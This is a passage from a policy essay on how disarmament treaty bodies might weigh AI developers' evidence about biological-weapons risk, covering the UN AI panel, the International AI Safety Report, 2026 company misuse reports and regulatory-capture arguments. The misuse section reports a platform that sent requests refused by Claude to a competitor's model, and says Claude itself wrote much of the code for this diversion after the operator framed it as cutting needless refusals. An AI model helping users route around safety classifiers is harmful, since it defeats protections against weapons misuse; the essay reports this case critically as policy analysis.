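Two disputes suggest how delegations might react if someone did present a company's findings. During the verification talks in August 2025, some were uneasy about any use of "open sources", a term broad enough to include a developer's published tests. The other dispute concerns the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists named after a Chinese city and endorsed by the InterAcademy Partnership. The United States supported them at the 2022 conference. In December 2025 it refused to endorse them in a paragraph that mentioned no other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the sentence about them. China said it could accept no wording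 weaker than "acknowledge". If the United States and China can dispute a code of conduct with that backing, an American company's secret test results would probably fare worse.

Someone hearing Meyer's remark about viruses would want to know whether the viruses could infect people, whether anyone had grown them in a laboratory and how much of the work the AI had done. A standing committee of experts could probably have answered these questions in a page, but there was none, so each delegation had to find the reports for itself.

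## The UN scientific panel on artificial intelligence and its 2026 report

The BWC still has no scientists of its own to judge research on AI, but the United Nations has had some since February 2026. The 40 experts on its Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence summarise AI research for every UN member. They include nationals of Russia, China, Iran and the United States, so a government that would dismiss an American company's system card might accept the same finding from the panel. Whether it should depends on how the panel handles the finding before passing it on.

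### Creation, members and vote

The UN General Assembly decided in September 2024 to create the panel and adopted its rules without a vote on 26 August 2025. *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) requires one summary report a year based on existing research. Members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The rules give them no power to test a model or demand documents from a company.

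Candidates for the panel must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep the disclosure up to date once appointed. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation. The rules do not exclude employees of AI companies. When the Assembly appointed them, Joëlle Barral worked at Google DeepMind and Silvio Savarese at the software company Salesforce. The panel's first report gives each member's name and country but not their employer, whereas the OPCW publishes the employers of the members of its working group on AI.

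On 12 February 2026 the General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members as a single list, by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Ukraine and Tunisia abstained. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member, who it said had links to Russian state institutions and helped to run a large state-owned bank. Britain voted in favour and asked the members to publish rules on how they would use evidence and handle disagreements.

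The Inquirer, a Philippine newspaper, reported that China and Russia also voted in favour. The governments most likely to distrust American companies therefore accepted the panel, while the United States rejected it. The Assembly could outvote the United States, but a BWC meeting cannot, and an American delegation could object there to any text that relied on the panel.

### What the panel wrote about weapons

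The panel's members first met in March 2026 and published the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* on 1 July (United Nations, 2026). They describe the text as a broad consensus that no member has to endorse in every detail. The first full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

Biological and chemical misuse takes up only a few sentences of the report's 58 pages. The summary lists biotechnology among the fields where AI may help novices do harm, but cites no source. A passage about hacking mentions that advanced models could help "private actors in the proliferation of biological or other threats", and cites one source.

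The third mention is in a list of seven subjects on which the panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions. The others include jobs, productivity, the environment and whether governance measures work. On weapons, the panel wrote that studies, which it did not cite, show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk is poorly understood.

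The panel was sure of the direction of the change but not of its size. The published trials support a narrower claim. Novices with AI models did much better on computer tasks, but in the Active Site trial, the largest in a laboratory, about as many people completed the core tasks without the models as with them. Nobody has tested whether AI helps people deploy a biological agent, and no ethical trial could. The entry's title also mentions chemical technologies, but its text covers only biology. The panel gave no confidence rating for either of its sentences on biological threats.

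The panel's mandate, which the Assembly restricted to the non-military domain, also limits its work. The panel concluded that chemical and biological misuse falls outside that mandate to the extent that it concerns the military. Its work can therefore cover a terrorist group but not a state's weapons programme. Because the treaties deal mainly with states, this restriction excludes much of what a treaty delegation would want to know.

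### The evidence dilemma

The panel's general comments on evidence are more useful to a delegation. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but research lags behind development, so the evidence may arrive too late. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) return to this dilemma throughout the *International AI Safety Report*, published in February, and also stress that governments that act early may entrench measures that don't work.

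Treaty bodies that decide by consensus are much more likely to act too late than too early, because they do nothing when delegations disagree. Companies can also use the dilemma over when to act as an excuse. A company with an alarming claim can use it to defend thin evidence, and a company that dislikes regulation can cite the same thin evidence to ask for more time.

The United Nations panel called the institutions that could assess models independently "embryonic". Companies largely design the tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the data that developers choose to share. Medicines and aircraft, by contrast, go through rigorous outside assessment. Without anything similar for AI, the panel wrote, assurance of safety depends largely on "developer goodwill".

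The ability to assess leading AI models can fairly be called "embryonic" in most of the world. Britain's AI Security Institute can test a leading model's hacking skills on its own network, but most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess such models at all. The panel also relies on tests done by others, because its job is to summarise research.

The panel also noted that developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain risk thresholds, and that they define these thresholds themselves, without standard tests or outside verification. Anthropic, for example, has changed its threshold for new biological weapons. Oddly, the panel supported its point about missing verification by citing two Anthropic web pages, one on the hacking skills of Claude Mythos Preview and the other on a project to secure software. Its criticism of the companies therefore rests partly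 on what a company published.

### The International AI Safety Report

The panel's co-chairs are Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who testified beside Amodei in 2023. Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in Britain. At least three other panel members advised on it, so the two reports are not independent.

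More than 30 writers produced the 2026 edition, most of them from universities and research institutes. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated experts to comment on drafts. The published list includes China, India and Ukraine, but not the United States, Russia or Iran. Britain's AI Security Institute supplied much of the secretariat, and the British government holds the copyright. A Russian delegation could therefore dismiss the report as a British document more easily than it could dismiss the UN panel.

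Eighteen companies also reviewed the draft, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers had full discretion over which comments to accept. Deloitte, which had graded the plans in a biological uplift trial run by Anthropic, was also a reviewer, so both companies could comment on how the report described the trial.

Bengio and colleagues mark evidence from developers with an asterisk in the reference list and beside each citation. A source gets an asterisk if a for-profit AI company published it or if more than half of its authors work for such companies. For example, one chart compares AI models with human experts on tests related to biological and chemical weapons, and all of its sources carry asterisks because the data came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Treaty bodies could copy this simple method.

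The asterisk depends only on who wrote a study, so a trial that companies fund and outsiders write up does not get one. The Active Site trial, which an industry body helped to fund, would probably have no asterisk. The label also does not indicate how good the evidence is.

The treatment of Anthropic's trial shows the difference. Bengio and colleagues write that a recent "real-world uplift study" found substantial help with tasks that stand in for acquiring a biological weapon. They mark the citation with its asterisk but do not name Anthropic in the sentence. They also omit that the trial's groups were small, that participants only wrote plans, and that all of them made critical failures. They criticise earlier studies for small samples, although OpenAI's 2024 trial had larger groups than Anthropic's. They later add that larger studies must confirm the results.

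Elsewhere they are more careful than the UN panel. They report that developers have studied chemical risks less than biological ones, that companies publish their results in varying detail or withhold them, and that it is unclear whether the tests overstate or understate the danger. They also cite evidence that did not come from the large developers, including a survey which found that only 3 per cent of 375 specialised biological AI tools had any safeguards.

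### Laundering or filtering

Panels like these may lend authority to company claims without adding evidence. A firm with a product to sell makes a claim, experts repeat it in neutral language with a footnote, and governments cite the experts. By then readers can no longer see that the claim came from the company, and nobody has rerun the test behind it.

The opposite argument is that panels filter companies' evidence. Experts can drop weak claims, add what the company left out and set conflicting results side by side. They also have reputations to protect and aren't selling a product. Without them, a delegation with no scientists would have to rely on the company's announcement or a news report about it.

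Both arguments can be tested by tracing, from document to document, the claim that in 2025 developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update published in October 2025, was the first of these documents to discuss it.

| Document | What readers learn | Who made the judgement | Is the doubt visible? |
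|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, 2025 | Stricter safeguards apply although the danger is unproven | Each company, about its own model | Yes |
| Bengio and colleagues, October 2025 | New models have extra safeguards | "Multiple leading developers" | Yes, the step is "precautionary" |
| Bengio and colleagues, February 2026 | Tests could not exclude help to novices | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with asterisks | Yes, with the companies' wording |
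| United Nations, July 2026 | Nothing about the safeguards, only that models could help private actors spread biological threats | "Recent evaluation standards" | Only in the word "potential" |

The February report names the companies, describes each one's policy and quotes OpenAI's admission that it lacked "definitive evidence". A delegate who read only that page of the report would understand the claim about as well as someone who had read the system cards.

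The UN panel does not repeat the claim. Its one sourced sentence on biological threats cites the October update, but it leaves out the developers and their caution and attributes the warning to "evaluation standards". That comes closer to laundering, because a reader cannot see that the source reports decisions by companies. The panel could have cited the fuller February edition, which it cites several times on other subjects. Haste is a more likely cause than bias, because the panel wrote its report in three months and the sentence appears in a passage about something else.

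That passage also devotes most of a page to software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model discovered, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. The panel states these results as facts and relies largely on the company for them. But the people who maintain a program can confirm a flaw when they repair it, and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, published its own count of 423 security fixes in April 2026. Repeating a company's claim does less harm when outsiders can check it, and they cannot check claims about biological uplift.

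The February report only reviewed published evidence, so it could not make the claim about novices more certain, but it described the claim accurately. A delegate who cites Anthropic's system card, the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN panel as three independent sources on biological risk may be counting one company's judgement more than once. The American slides on Ukraine's laboratories made the same mistake easy to make.

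### Whether disarmament bodies have used them

There is no public sign that a BWC, CWC or NPT body has relied on either report. This is partly because the OPCW's working group on AI did its research in 2025 and the NPT review conference ended in May 2026, both before the UN panel had published anything. Neither report has a section on nuclear weapons, so the conference would have found little in them anyway.

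The BWC's August session was the first real opportunity. Meyer's remark about AI-designed viruses left open whether they could infect people. In February, Bengio and colleagues had reported that the virus in what was probably the same research infects bacteria, not humans. A one-line reference to that finding would have helped the delegations.

Guterres presented the panel's report to the press himself, according to a United Nations transcript. The press accounts of his December message to BWC delegates did not mention the panel.

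In the February report, Bengio and colleagues also warn that researchers who study how AI might assist weapons development, or publish what they find, risk inadvertently breaching the BWC or the CWC, which is one reason these researchers use proxy tasks. Only the treaties' members can settle this problem. If they agreed on which tests the treaties allow, outside researchers could gather some of the evidence that delegations now have to get from companies.

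## Company reports of attempted biological misuse in 2026

In September 2026 two companies published evidence of what people had tried to do with AI, whereas system cards and uplift trials measure how much a model could help someone. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 8 September, included one biological case. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published two days later, included five. Anthropic believed no private company had published such evidence before. To produce it, the companies had to judge what strangers intended, as intelligence agencies do.

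### What the two companies reported

In the Google case, a user tried to create a guide to developing a biological weapon, according to *Trump-Xi Summit*, an article by NTI's biological policy specialist Nathan Paxton. The request was plainly about biological weapons, but a terrorist, a hoaxer or someone testing the safeguards might have made it.

Anthropic's cases are harder to interpret. They involved working scientists whose research could lead to medicines or, in other hands, to weapons.

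| Research | What worried Anthropic | What Claude supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Work to enhance the virus, planned at a military institute; hidden location | Nothing for the first grant application; later, editing of research papers |
| Bird flu | Study of how the virus adapts to mammals; hidden location and identity | Weeks of help with planning, data analysis and writing, from weaker models |
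| Orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox | A state-linked laboratory; access through a covert reseller | A complete grant application in about an hour |
| Venoms | A state-supported programme; existing concerns about such toxins in that location | Help with a catalogue of venom toxins and software to optimise them |
| Other toxins | A national programme; deliberately vague progress reports | Help with redesigning toxins and writing the reports |

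In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier, a program that screens requests, blocked the chikungunya application. Staff traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists, some with military employers. The platform disguised its users' location and, when Claude refused a request, sent it to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and informed the other AI companies affected and "government authorities". The operator returned within days, and Claude then wrote much of the code that diverted refused requests, because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

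The classifier also kept the bird flu researcher from using Anthropic's stronger models, and the company judged that the help the researcher did receive was mostly clerical. The classifier did not stop the other three projects. Anthropic had designed it to keep novices from getting help with known weapons, not to assess experts working on new compounds, and the orthopoxvirus application was explicitly about weakening a virus.

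Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries. It did not say which governments it had informed or what it had given them. The chikungunya case was the only one in which it specifically reported informing any government. It wrote of the scientists, "We do not assert that they intended harm", and did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat.

Press coverage left out some of this caution. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* explained that the company could not tell whether the research was legitimate. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) described efforts by "bad actors". The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that scientists had used the models "to develop biological weapons", which Anthropic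 never claimed. Two of the three headlines also say that Anthropic blocked the misuse, although Claude had helped in every case before the company closed the accounts.

### Inferring intent from a user's account

Anthropic considered together the type of research, the scientist's employer and country, and whether anyone had hidden anything. It did not expect an open admission because, in its view, a person who states a harmful aim is often unsophisticated, while a serious weapons programme may look like ordinary medical research even to its own staff. It gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons organisation, where most of the thousands of researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

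The example is good, but the reasoning gives an innocent scientist no way to look innocent. An open threat counts against the user, and even a credible medical purpose may be a disguise. Russia's questions about the Ukrainian laboratories put the accused in a similar position.

Hiding one's location is also weaker evidence of weapons work than it seems. Anthropic does not offer its service in the countries concerned, so a vaccine researcher there would have to disguise their location to use it, just as a weapons scientist would. Anthropic banned the accounts in the venom and toxin cases for breaking this regional rule, so the bans do not show that the users were developing weapons.

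How much a sign should count depends on how often innocent people show it too. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1 in 100 virology projects in a country serves a weapons programme. A military partner appears in 90 per cent of those projects and in 30 per cent of the rest. The probability that a project with a military partner serves a weapons programme is then:

(0.01 × 0.90) ÷ (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.30) = 0.03

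Every user in that country has to hide their location, so a hidden location would leave the probability at 0.01. Four independent signs, each as strong a piece of evidence as the military partner, would raise it to about 0.45, so Anthropic was right to combine them. But state funding, a military partner and secrecy tend to occur together, which makes them weaker evidence than independent signs would be. Anthropic has not published how often legitimate laboratories show any of these signs.

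It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to what it called "adversarial state institutions" and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, meaning that the results could serve peaceful or hostile ends. It reported no similar review of American or European laboratories, so readers cannot tell whether the proportion with dual-use potential was unusual.

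Anthropic had a better reason to suspect the researcher who had Claude obscure the identity of toxins, because the regional ban does not explain the concealment. But the researcher may have been protecting an unpublished discovery or following a sponsor's secrecy rules.

The subject of research rarely shows whether it is meant for a weapon. A Google DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times* that information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon" (Chivers, 2026, *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*). In 2011, laboratories in the Netherlands and the United States did comparable research on how bird flu adapts to mammals, with American government funding. The work caused a long argument about safety but was not part of a weapons programme.

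Anthropic's least careful conclusion was about bird flu. It described the project as a plan in its very early phases, by a group that probably had access to samples of the virus. It then cited the case as evidence of active laboratory programmes developing the knowledge and materials for strains with enhanced pandemic potential. The published summary doesn't support that conclusion, though the conversations themselves may.

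### How this compares with national intelligence

A company can have more direct access to its sources than a spy agency. Anthropic had the conversations themselves, whereas the CIA heard Curveball's story about Iraq only second-hand. Scientists may also tell a chatbot things they would never tell a foreign official. Anthropic wrote that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets" useful for defence.

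But a conversation covers only part of a project. Anthropic could not visit the laboratories or see any work the scientists did with other models.

Intelligence agencies can reduce errors by comparing unrelated sources, but Anthropic had few. In the venom case it relied partly on "international compliance assessments" of the location, which it did not identify. If a government that wrote one of these assessments later cites Anthropic's report as confirmation, it will be repeating its own suspicion.

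Independent confirmation may be possible in the chikungunya case, because the platform sent some requests to a competitor's model and that company may have its own records of the same research. The same conclusion from two rival firms with separate records would be much more convincing than Anthropic's alone.

Accountability is Anthropic's weakest point. Official inquiries re-examined the CIA's sources after the Iraq war, but no outside body reviews Anthropic's judgements, and a scientist whom it wrongly suspects may never learn what it told a government. Anthropic could let an outside panel read the conversations, with the names removed, and report whether they support the published summaries. Anthropic did state its doubts about intent more openly than Powell stated the doubts about his sources in 2003.

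### When an American company points abroad

In the same report, Anthropic did name the countries in six cases of work on conventional weapons: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. It explained that naming the biologists or their laboratories could expose them to harm. That is a good reason, but readers who see "adversarial state institutions" will guess which countries are meant, probably starting with China and Russia, and an unnamed country cannot easily defend itself.

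Only a State Party can bring a complaint under the BWC, so a government would have to adopt the company's accusation and present private conversations that an American firm had passed to it. The accused state would probably call this espionage. It could also ask whether Anthropic watches American laboratories as closely. If the accusation were wrong, scientists in that country would have one more reason not to discuss sensitive work with foreigners, and the treaty depends on their openness.

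Accusations of hacking and of copying AI models show how such a dispute might go. In November 2025 Anthropic attributed a cyberattack to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence" but did not disclose how it had identified the hackers. China's Foreign Ministry objected to "accusations made without evidence", according to The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025). In September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused four Chinese AI developers of copying American models, and China rejected the accusation, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Because the agencies made the accusation in their own name, Beijing was responding to a government rather than a company. Two days after the agencies' accusation, Anthropic published a report making similar accusations against the same four developers. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the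 agencies' case came from American companies.

No government appears to have replied directly to the biological cases, and none had to, because Anthropic did not name any. China did respond to a related essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published on 12 September. The essay called for continued limits on chip sales to China and warned that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger. *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as answering that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI.

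The next day a Bloomberg reporter asked how China assessed the risk that AI could help make biological weapons, according to Beijing Daily. Guo replied that China took AI's risks seriously and had just issued a new version of its safety framework. He added that a few countries or companies could not find an effective solution alone, and that the UN should be the main channel. He did not assess the biological weapons risk in his answer, which the Chinese news site TMTPost published in full.

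### Paxton on perception

Paxton thinks the more important question is how governments interpret claims like these. Biological weapons are cheap and potentially devastating but also slow and unpredictable, so a state's reasons for wanting them are not obvious. He looks for those reasons in the state's wider aims, such as security, prestige or the survival of its regime, which depend partly on how it sees its rivals.

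Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act on their reading of ambiguous signals more than on objective facts. They tend to assume the worst, and suspicion in one area of rivalry spreads to others. Prominent Americans say that AI may become powerful enough to end humanity, and some also want to keep China from sharing in the benefits of AI. China could see these positions as a threat whatever Washington intends, and might conclude that the United States has become more interested in biological weapons. Defensive steps by either country would then alarm the other, a pattern known as the security dilemma.

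On this argument, a model that gives little real uplift could still set off an arms race if governments believe it gives a lot. Anthropic's report is one of the ambiguous signals that a government might misread.

There is some evidence for the first step of Paxton's argument. Chinese officials thought that Anthropic's Mythos models could serve as offensive weapons and asked why the company denied China access, according to The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons*, which cited Bloomberg. But their concern was hacking, and Paxton's argument depends on the suspicion spreading to biology. He says this could happen but gives no evidence that it has.

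In one possible reply, the policy analyst James Lewis argues that AI makes sophisticated weapons easier to design but not easier or safer to use, since they may infect the attacker. A state that believes its rival has such a weapon therefore has little reason to copy it. This argument applies better to using weapons than to acquiring them, because Lewis himself notes that states, particularly Russia, have built stockpiles.

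Shared fear can also lead rivals to cooperate. Before Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in May 2026, analysts described AI-designed biological weapons as a worry the two leaders shared, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi-Trump talks*. Lewis attributes much of Cold War arms control to a similar fear after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Paxton is probably right that perceptions matter, but they could lead to restraint as easily as to an arms race.

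### Lewis on companies at the table

Lewis also argues that companies should not negotiate as the equals of states. An agreement needs the leaders of the major nuclear powers to see the same danger and decide to act on it, and each additional participant makes that harder. He warns that a "Davos-style format", with well-meaning executives sitting beside governments, could turn negotiations into seminars. For the same reason, he thinks the UN is the wrong place to begin. Guo agrees that companies cannot solve the problem, but draws the opposite conclusion about the UN.

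Amodei's essay strengthens Lewis's case. A company that asks Washington to restrict China, two days after publishing evidence about scientists in unnamed countries, would have trouble persuading Chinese negotiators that it is a neutral expert. It also has commercial interests, and only a state can promise to open its laboratories or punish its citizens.

The main reply is that companies hold evidence that governments lack. Anthropic says AI providers see signs of threats that governments and international organisations do not, and its five cases partly support this. If negotiators kept companies out entirely, they would depend on whatever the firms chose to publish.

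Seminars are also useful when governments are not talking. In the *CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity*, a Chinese and an American non-governmental organisation agreed to promote exchanges, workshops and joint training. The statement binds neither government, but it keeps specialists in both countries in contact.

Lewis objects to companies taking part as equals, but that objection would still allow them to give evidence. The chemical industry advised governments on inspections during the CWC negotiations, but the states decided what to sign. Negotiators could ask Anthropic and Google to bring their records, question the staff who made the judgements, and then continue negotiating without the companies.

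## The charge of hype and regulatory capture

Critics discount AI developers' warnings because the developers profit from them, and usually call the problem hype or regulatory capture. Treaty negotiators have questioned companies with money at stake before. In the 1980s and 1990s the American chemical industry wanted a ban on chemical weapons and offered evidence that inspections would be safe for business. A few years later the American drug industry opposed routine visits to its plants under the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that the visits would do harm.

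### Chemical makers and the inspections they helped to design

In the 1960s American chemical companies lobbied against the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 agreement that prohibits the use of chemical weapons in war. Their reputation then suffered from Agent Orange, the contaminated herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and from the 1984 gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. By 1990 firms were refusing to sell the US Army an ingredient for new chemical weapons. Supporting a treaty to ban such weapons was one way to repair the industry's reputation.

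The world's chemical companies took an active part in the talks from 1986, according to NACWC's *Genesis and Historical Development*, a history by the Indian authority that applies the CWC. In the United States, the Chemical Manufacturers Association ran seven full trial inspections at chemical plants and helped write the rules on what inspectors could see. Its 193 members had more than 90 per cent of the country's capacity for basic chemicals. These figures come from *Industry, business support CWC* (1997), a White House fact sheet that the Federation of American Scientists keeps online. The association's president, Fred Webber, told senators that it had put the rules through "live-fire tests over and over again" and that the treaty was no threat to American business.

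The industry also wanted to protect its exports. The CWC restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and the association estimated that $500 million to $600 million of trade a year would be at risk if the United States did not join. Webber made the same point to the Senate in a letter reproduced in FAS's *Business backs the CWC*. Yet according to a report of a speech that FAS also keeps, one of the association's executives said every senator he visited was surprised that the industry supported the treaty. The senators seem to have assumed the industry was arguing against its own interest, which would have made its support more persuasive than it deserved to be.

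Opponents of the Chemical Weapons Convention made an early version of the capture argument. At a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in April 1997, published as *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), the chairman, Jesse Helms, quoted the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had testified that big companies deal with governments so easily that this becomes "a sort of barrier to entry" for smaller ones. Helms added that the Chemical Manufacturers Association spoke for fewer than 200 companies, while the treaty might affect as many as 8,000. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) argued that the government's trial inspections suggested companies would lose confidential information.

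Joe Biden, then the committee's senior Democrat, answered by citing the treaty's thresholds. Fewer than 50 American plants came under the two strictest categories. About 100 came under the third, which applied only above 30 tons. As many as 1,800 companies would have to report their output of ordinary organic chemicals, most of them on a short form. Breweries, textile makers and plastics companies would have no duties. Any senator could check this answer against the text. The Senate approved the treaty later that month.

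Rumsfeld may well have been right that large firms would cope better, but that did not show that the association was wrong about trade secrets, and its claim held up. Rosenberg's *Allergic Reaction* reports that Donald Mahley, a senior American arms control official, told Congress in September 2000 that CWC inspections had shown that companies could adequately protect confidential information.

### Drug makers and the visits they opposed

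From 1995 to 2001 the BWC's members negotiated a protocol, an additional agreement that would have given the treaty some of the checks it lacks. Under the draft, states would declare relevant sites every year, and inspectors could investigate a site after an accusation. Inspectors would also visit some declared sites without an accusation. The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the drug industry's main trade association, accepted the declarations and the investigations but opposed visits without an accusation.

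*Implementing the Biological Weapons Convention Protocol in the United States* (Klotz, Chevrier and colleagues, 2000), written jointly by members of PhRMA and the FAS, explained the disagreement over the visits. The FAS members thought the visits essential, while the industry members thought the visits' value did not outweigh the risk to trade secrets and to a plant's reputation. Much of a drug company's investment can lie in a single strain of bacteria, and according to an American bill of the time, losing one during an inspection could cost billions of dollars.

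Drug makers also argued that the visits would not work. Seachrist, a reporter for the industry news service BioWorld, described a letter in which three trade associations told the Clinton administration that the risks of one type of visit, which they called a "low-hurdle challenge inspection," far outweighed its benefits. Industry officials said that a company expecting inspectors could flush its equipment with bleach, a fair technical point that also suited the companies.

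Governments could test both arguments, and some did. By 2001 other countries, most of them American allies, had reported to the negotiators on 12 trial visits. All 12 reports concluded that visits would strengthen the treaty and that companies could protect confidential information. Rosenberg points out that the United States had reported none. She chaired the FAS's working group on verification and wanted the protocol to pass, but the negotiators also had the reports themselves. American drug companies were relying partly on one bad experience, a 1994 visit to a Pfizer plant by Russian officials, which the State Department had handled poorly.

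On 25 July 2001 Mahley told the negotiators that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, gave two main reasons. He said the protocol would not catch cheats, because the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites. He also said it would endanger national security and business information, since even a plant's capacity can reveal the size of its market. By contrast, he quoted an unnamed delegation as saying that trade secrets were "the concern of only a few advanced countries" and that the text should not mention them.

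Whitehair and Brugger report in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection* that no other country opposed the draft at that session. Delegations then failed to agree even on a report of the talks, because they disagreed over whether it should blame the United States.

The companies' objections were probably not decisive. Ten months earlier, Mahley had told Congress he was confident the United States could protect biological firms as well as it had protected chemical ones. Rosenberg argued that officials had encouraged the industry to complain and used its complaints to avoid stating their own concerns. The Defense Department and the CIA had secret biodefence research that visits might have exposed. In *The BWC Protocol*, Ward (2004) thought the talks would have failed even without the American rejection.

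The chemical and drug industries both had a stake in the result, so self-interest can't explain why the chemical industry's claim about trade secrets is so much easier to trust than the drug industry's. The chemical industry had tested inspections in its own plants, and real inspections later confirmed what it reported. Neither Washington nor the drug industry gave the negotiators a comparable test. The 2001 talks also suggest that a government may adopt a company's argument because it supports a decision the government has already made. A government could use an accusation against a company in the same way.

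### Who accuses the AI developers

The most prominent accuser is David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI. According to Fortune (2026), he argues that Anthropic uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would eliminate competition from start-ups and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) quoted him as saying, "I think this is becoming a panic".

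Sacks's evidence is mostly about motive. Gavin Baker, another investor, supported him by repeating a story from several people he trusted, in which Amodei said that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. The story is second-hand, and even if accurate, it shows ambition rather than a false statement about risk. Amodei replied on X that equating regulation with regulatory capture was "an overly simplified picture of the world", and that many people outside Silicon Valley see regulation as a limit on corporate power.

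In July 2026 the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones, led Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies to sign a letter asking Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, was the best-known company not to sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that critics accused it of protecting its business from competition, and that Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban. The signers also have interests in the matter, since Nvidia, for example, sells the chips on which open-weight models run.

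Academic and left-leaning critics mostly accept that AI needs regulation but do not want the companies to design it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026), a professor who studies technology and politics, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race, preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wrote that Trump was foolish to reject regulation but that the country should not leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI.

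Other critics accuse Anthropic of something close to the opposite of exaggeration. On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Next Web reported that its signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, and included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They objected that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. That race is as dangerous as the signers fear only if the warnings are sound, in which case Sacks's explanation of the warnings is mostly irrelevant. Critics who call Anthropic insincere may therefore disagree completely about the danger, and a delegate should not count them as one body of opinion.

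No treaty delegation appears to have accused the developers of regulatory capture on the record. China has come closest, complaining about "exclusive clubs" and referring to "fearmongering" in answer to Amodei's September essay. Jack Clark of Anthropic himself raised the risk of capture at the Security Council in 2023. An American diplomat who cited these companies' findings at a BWC meeting would be contradicting a White House adviser who calls such fears a panic.

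### What the companies asked for in 2026

In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and former security officials in asking Congress to regulate the sale of synthetic DNA, which laboratories order online and someone could use to rebuild a virus. The signers wanted every seller to check orders for dangerous sequences, verify its customers and keep records. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Washington think tank, helped to organise the letter and gives the full text in *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). NSCEB (2026), a US commission on biotechnology and national security, counted 69 signatures when the letter appeared.

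The letter's signers were cautious about AI. They wrote that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, but that the evidence on what this means for present threats is "genuinely mixed". They saw "a real possibility" that the knowledge barriers to biological weapons would erode, and added that the case for screening did not depend on any particular view of AI.

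Other people repeated the warning with less of this caution. In the headline of *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the executives warn that AI is making it "too easy to design and create bioweapons". In a letter to the White House science office, Senator Ossoff (2026) quoted the passage about eroding barriers but not the admission, in the sentence before it, that the evidence was mixed. A delegate who read either version would think the companies had claimed more than they did.

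Regulatory capture is a poor explanation for this letter. The proposed rules apply to companies that sell DNA or the machines that make it, so they would not hinder a small AI company competing with Anthropic. The signatories include Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, a book that criticises exaggerated claims about AI, and two researchers known for work on open models. A more plausible suspicion is that AI companies were happy to pass the cost of safety to another industry. Some DNA sellers signed too, but they had their own interest in the rules, because many of the largest already screen their orders and a legal duty would impose the same cost on competitors that do not.

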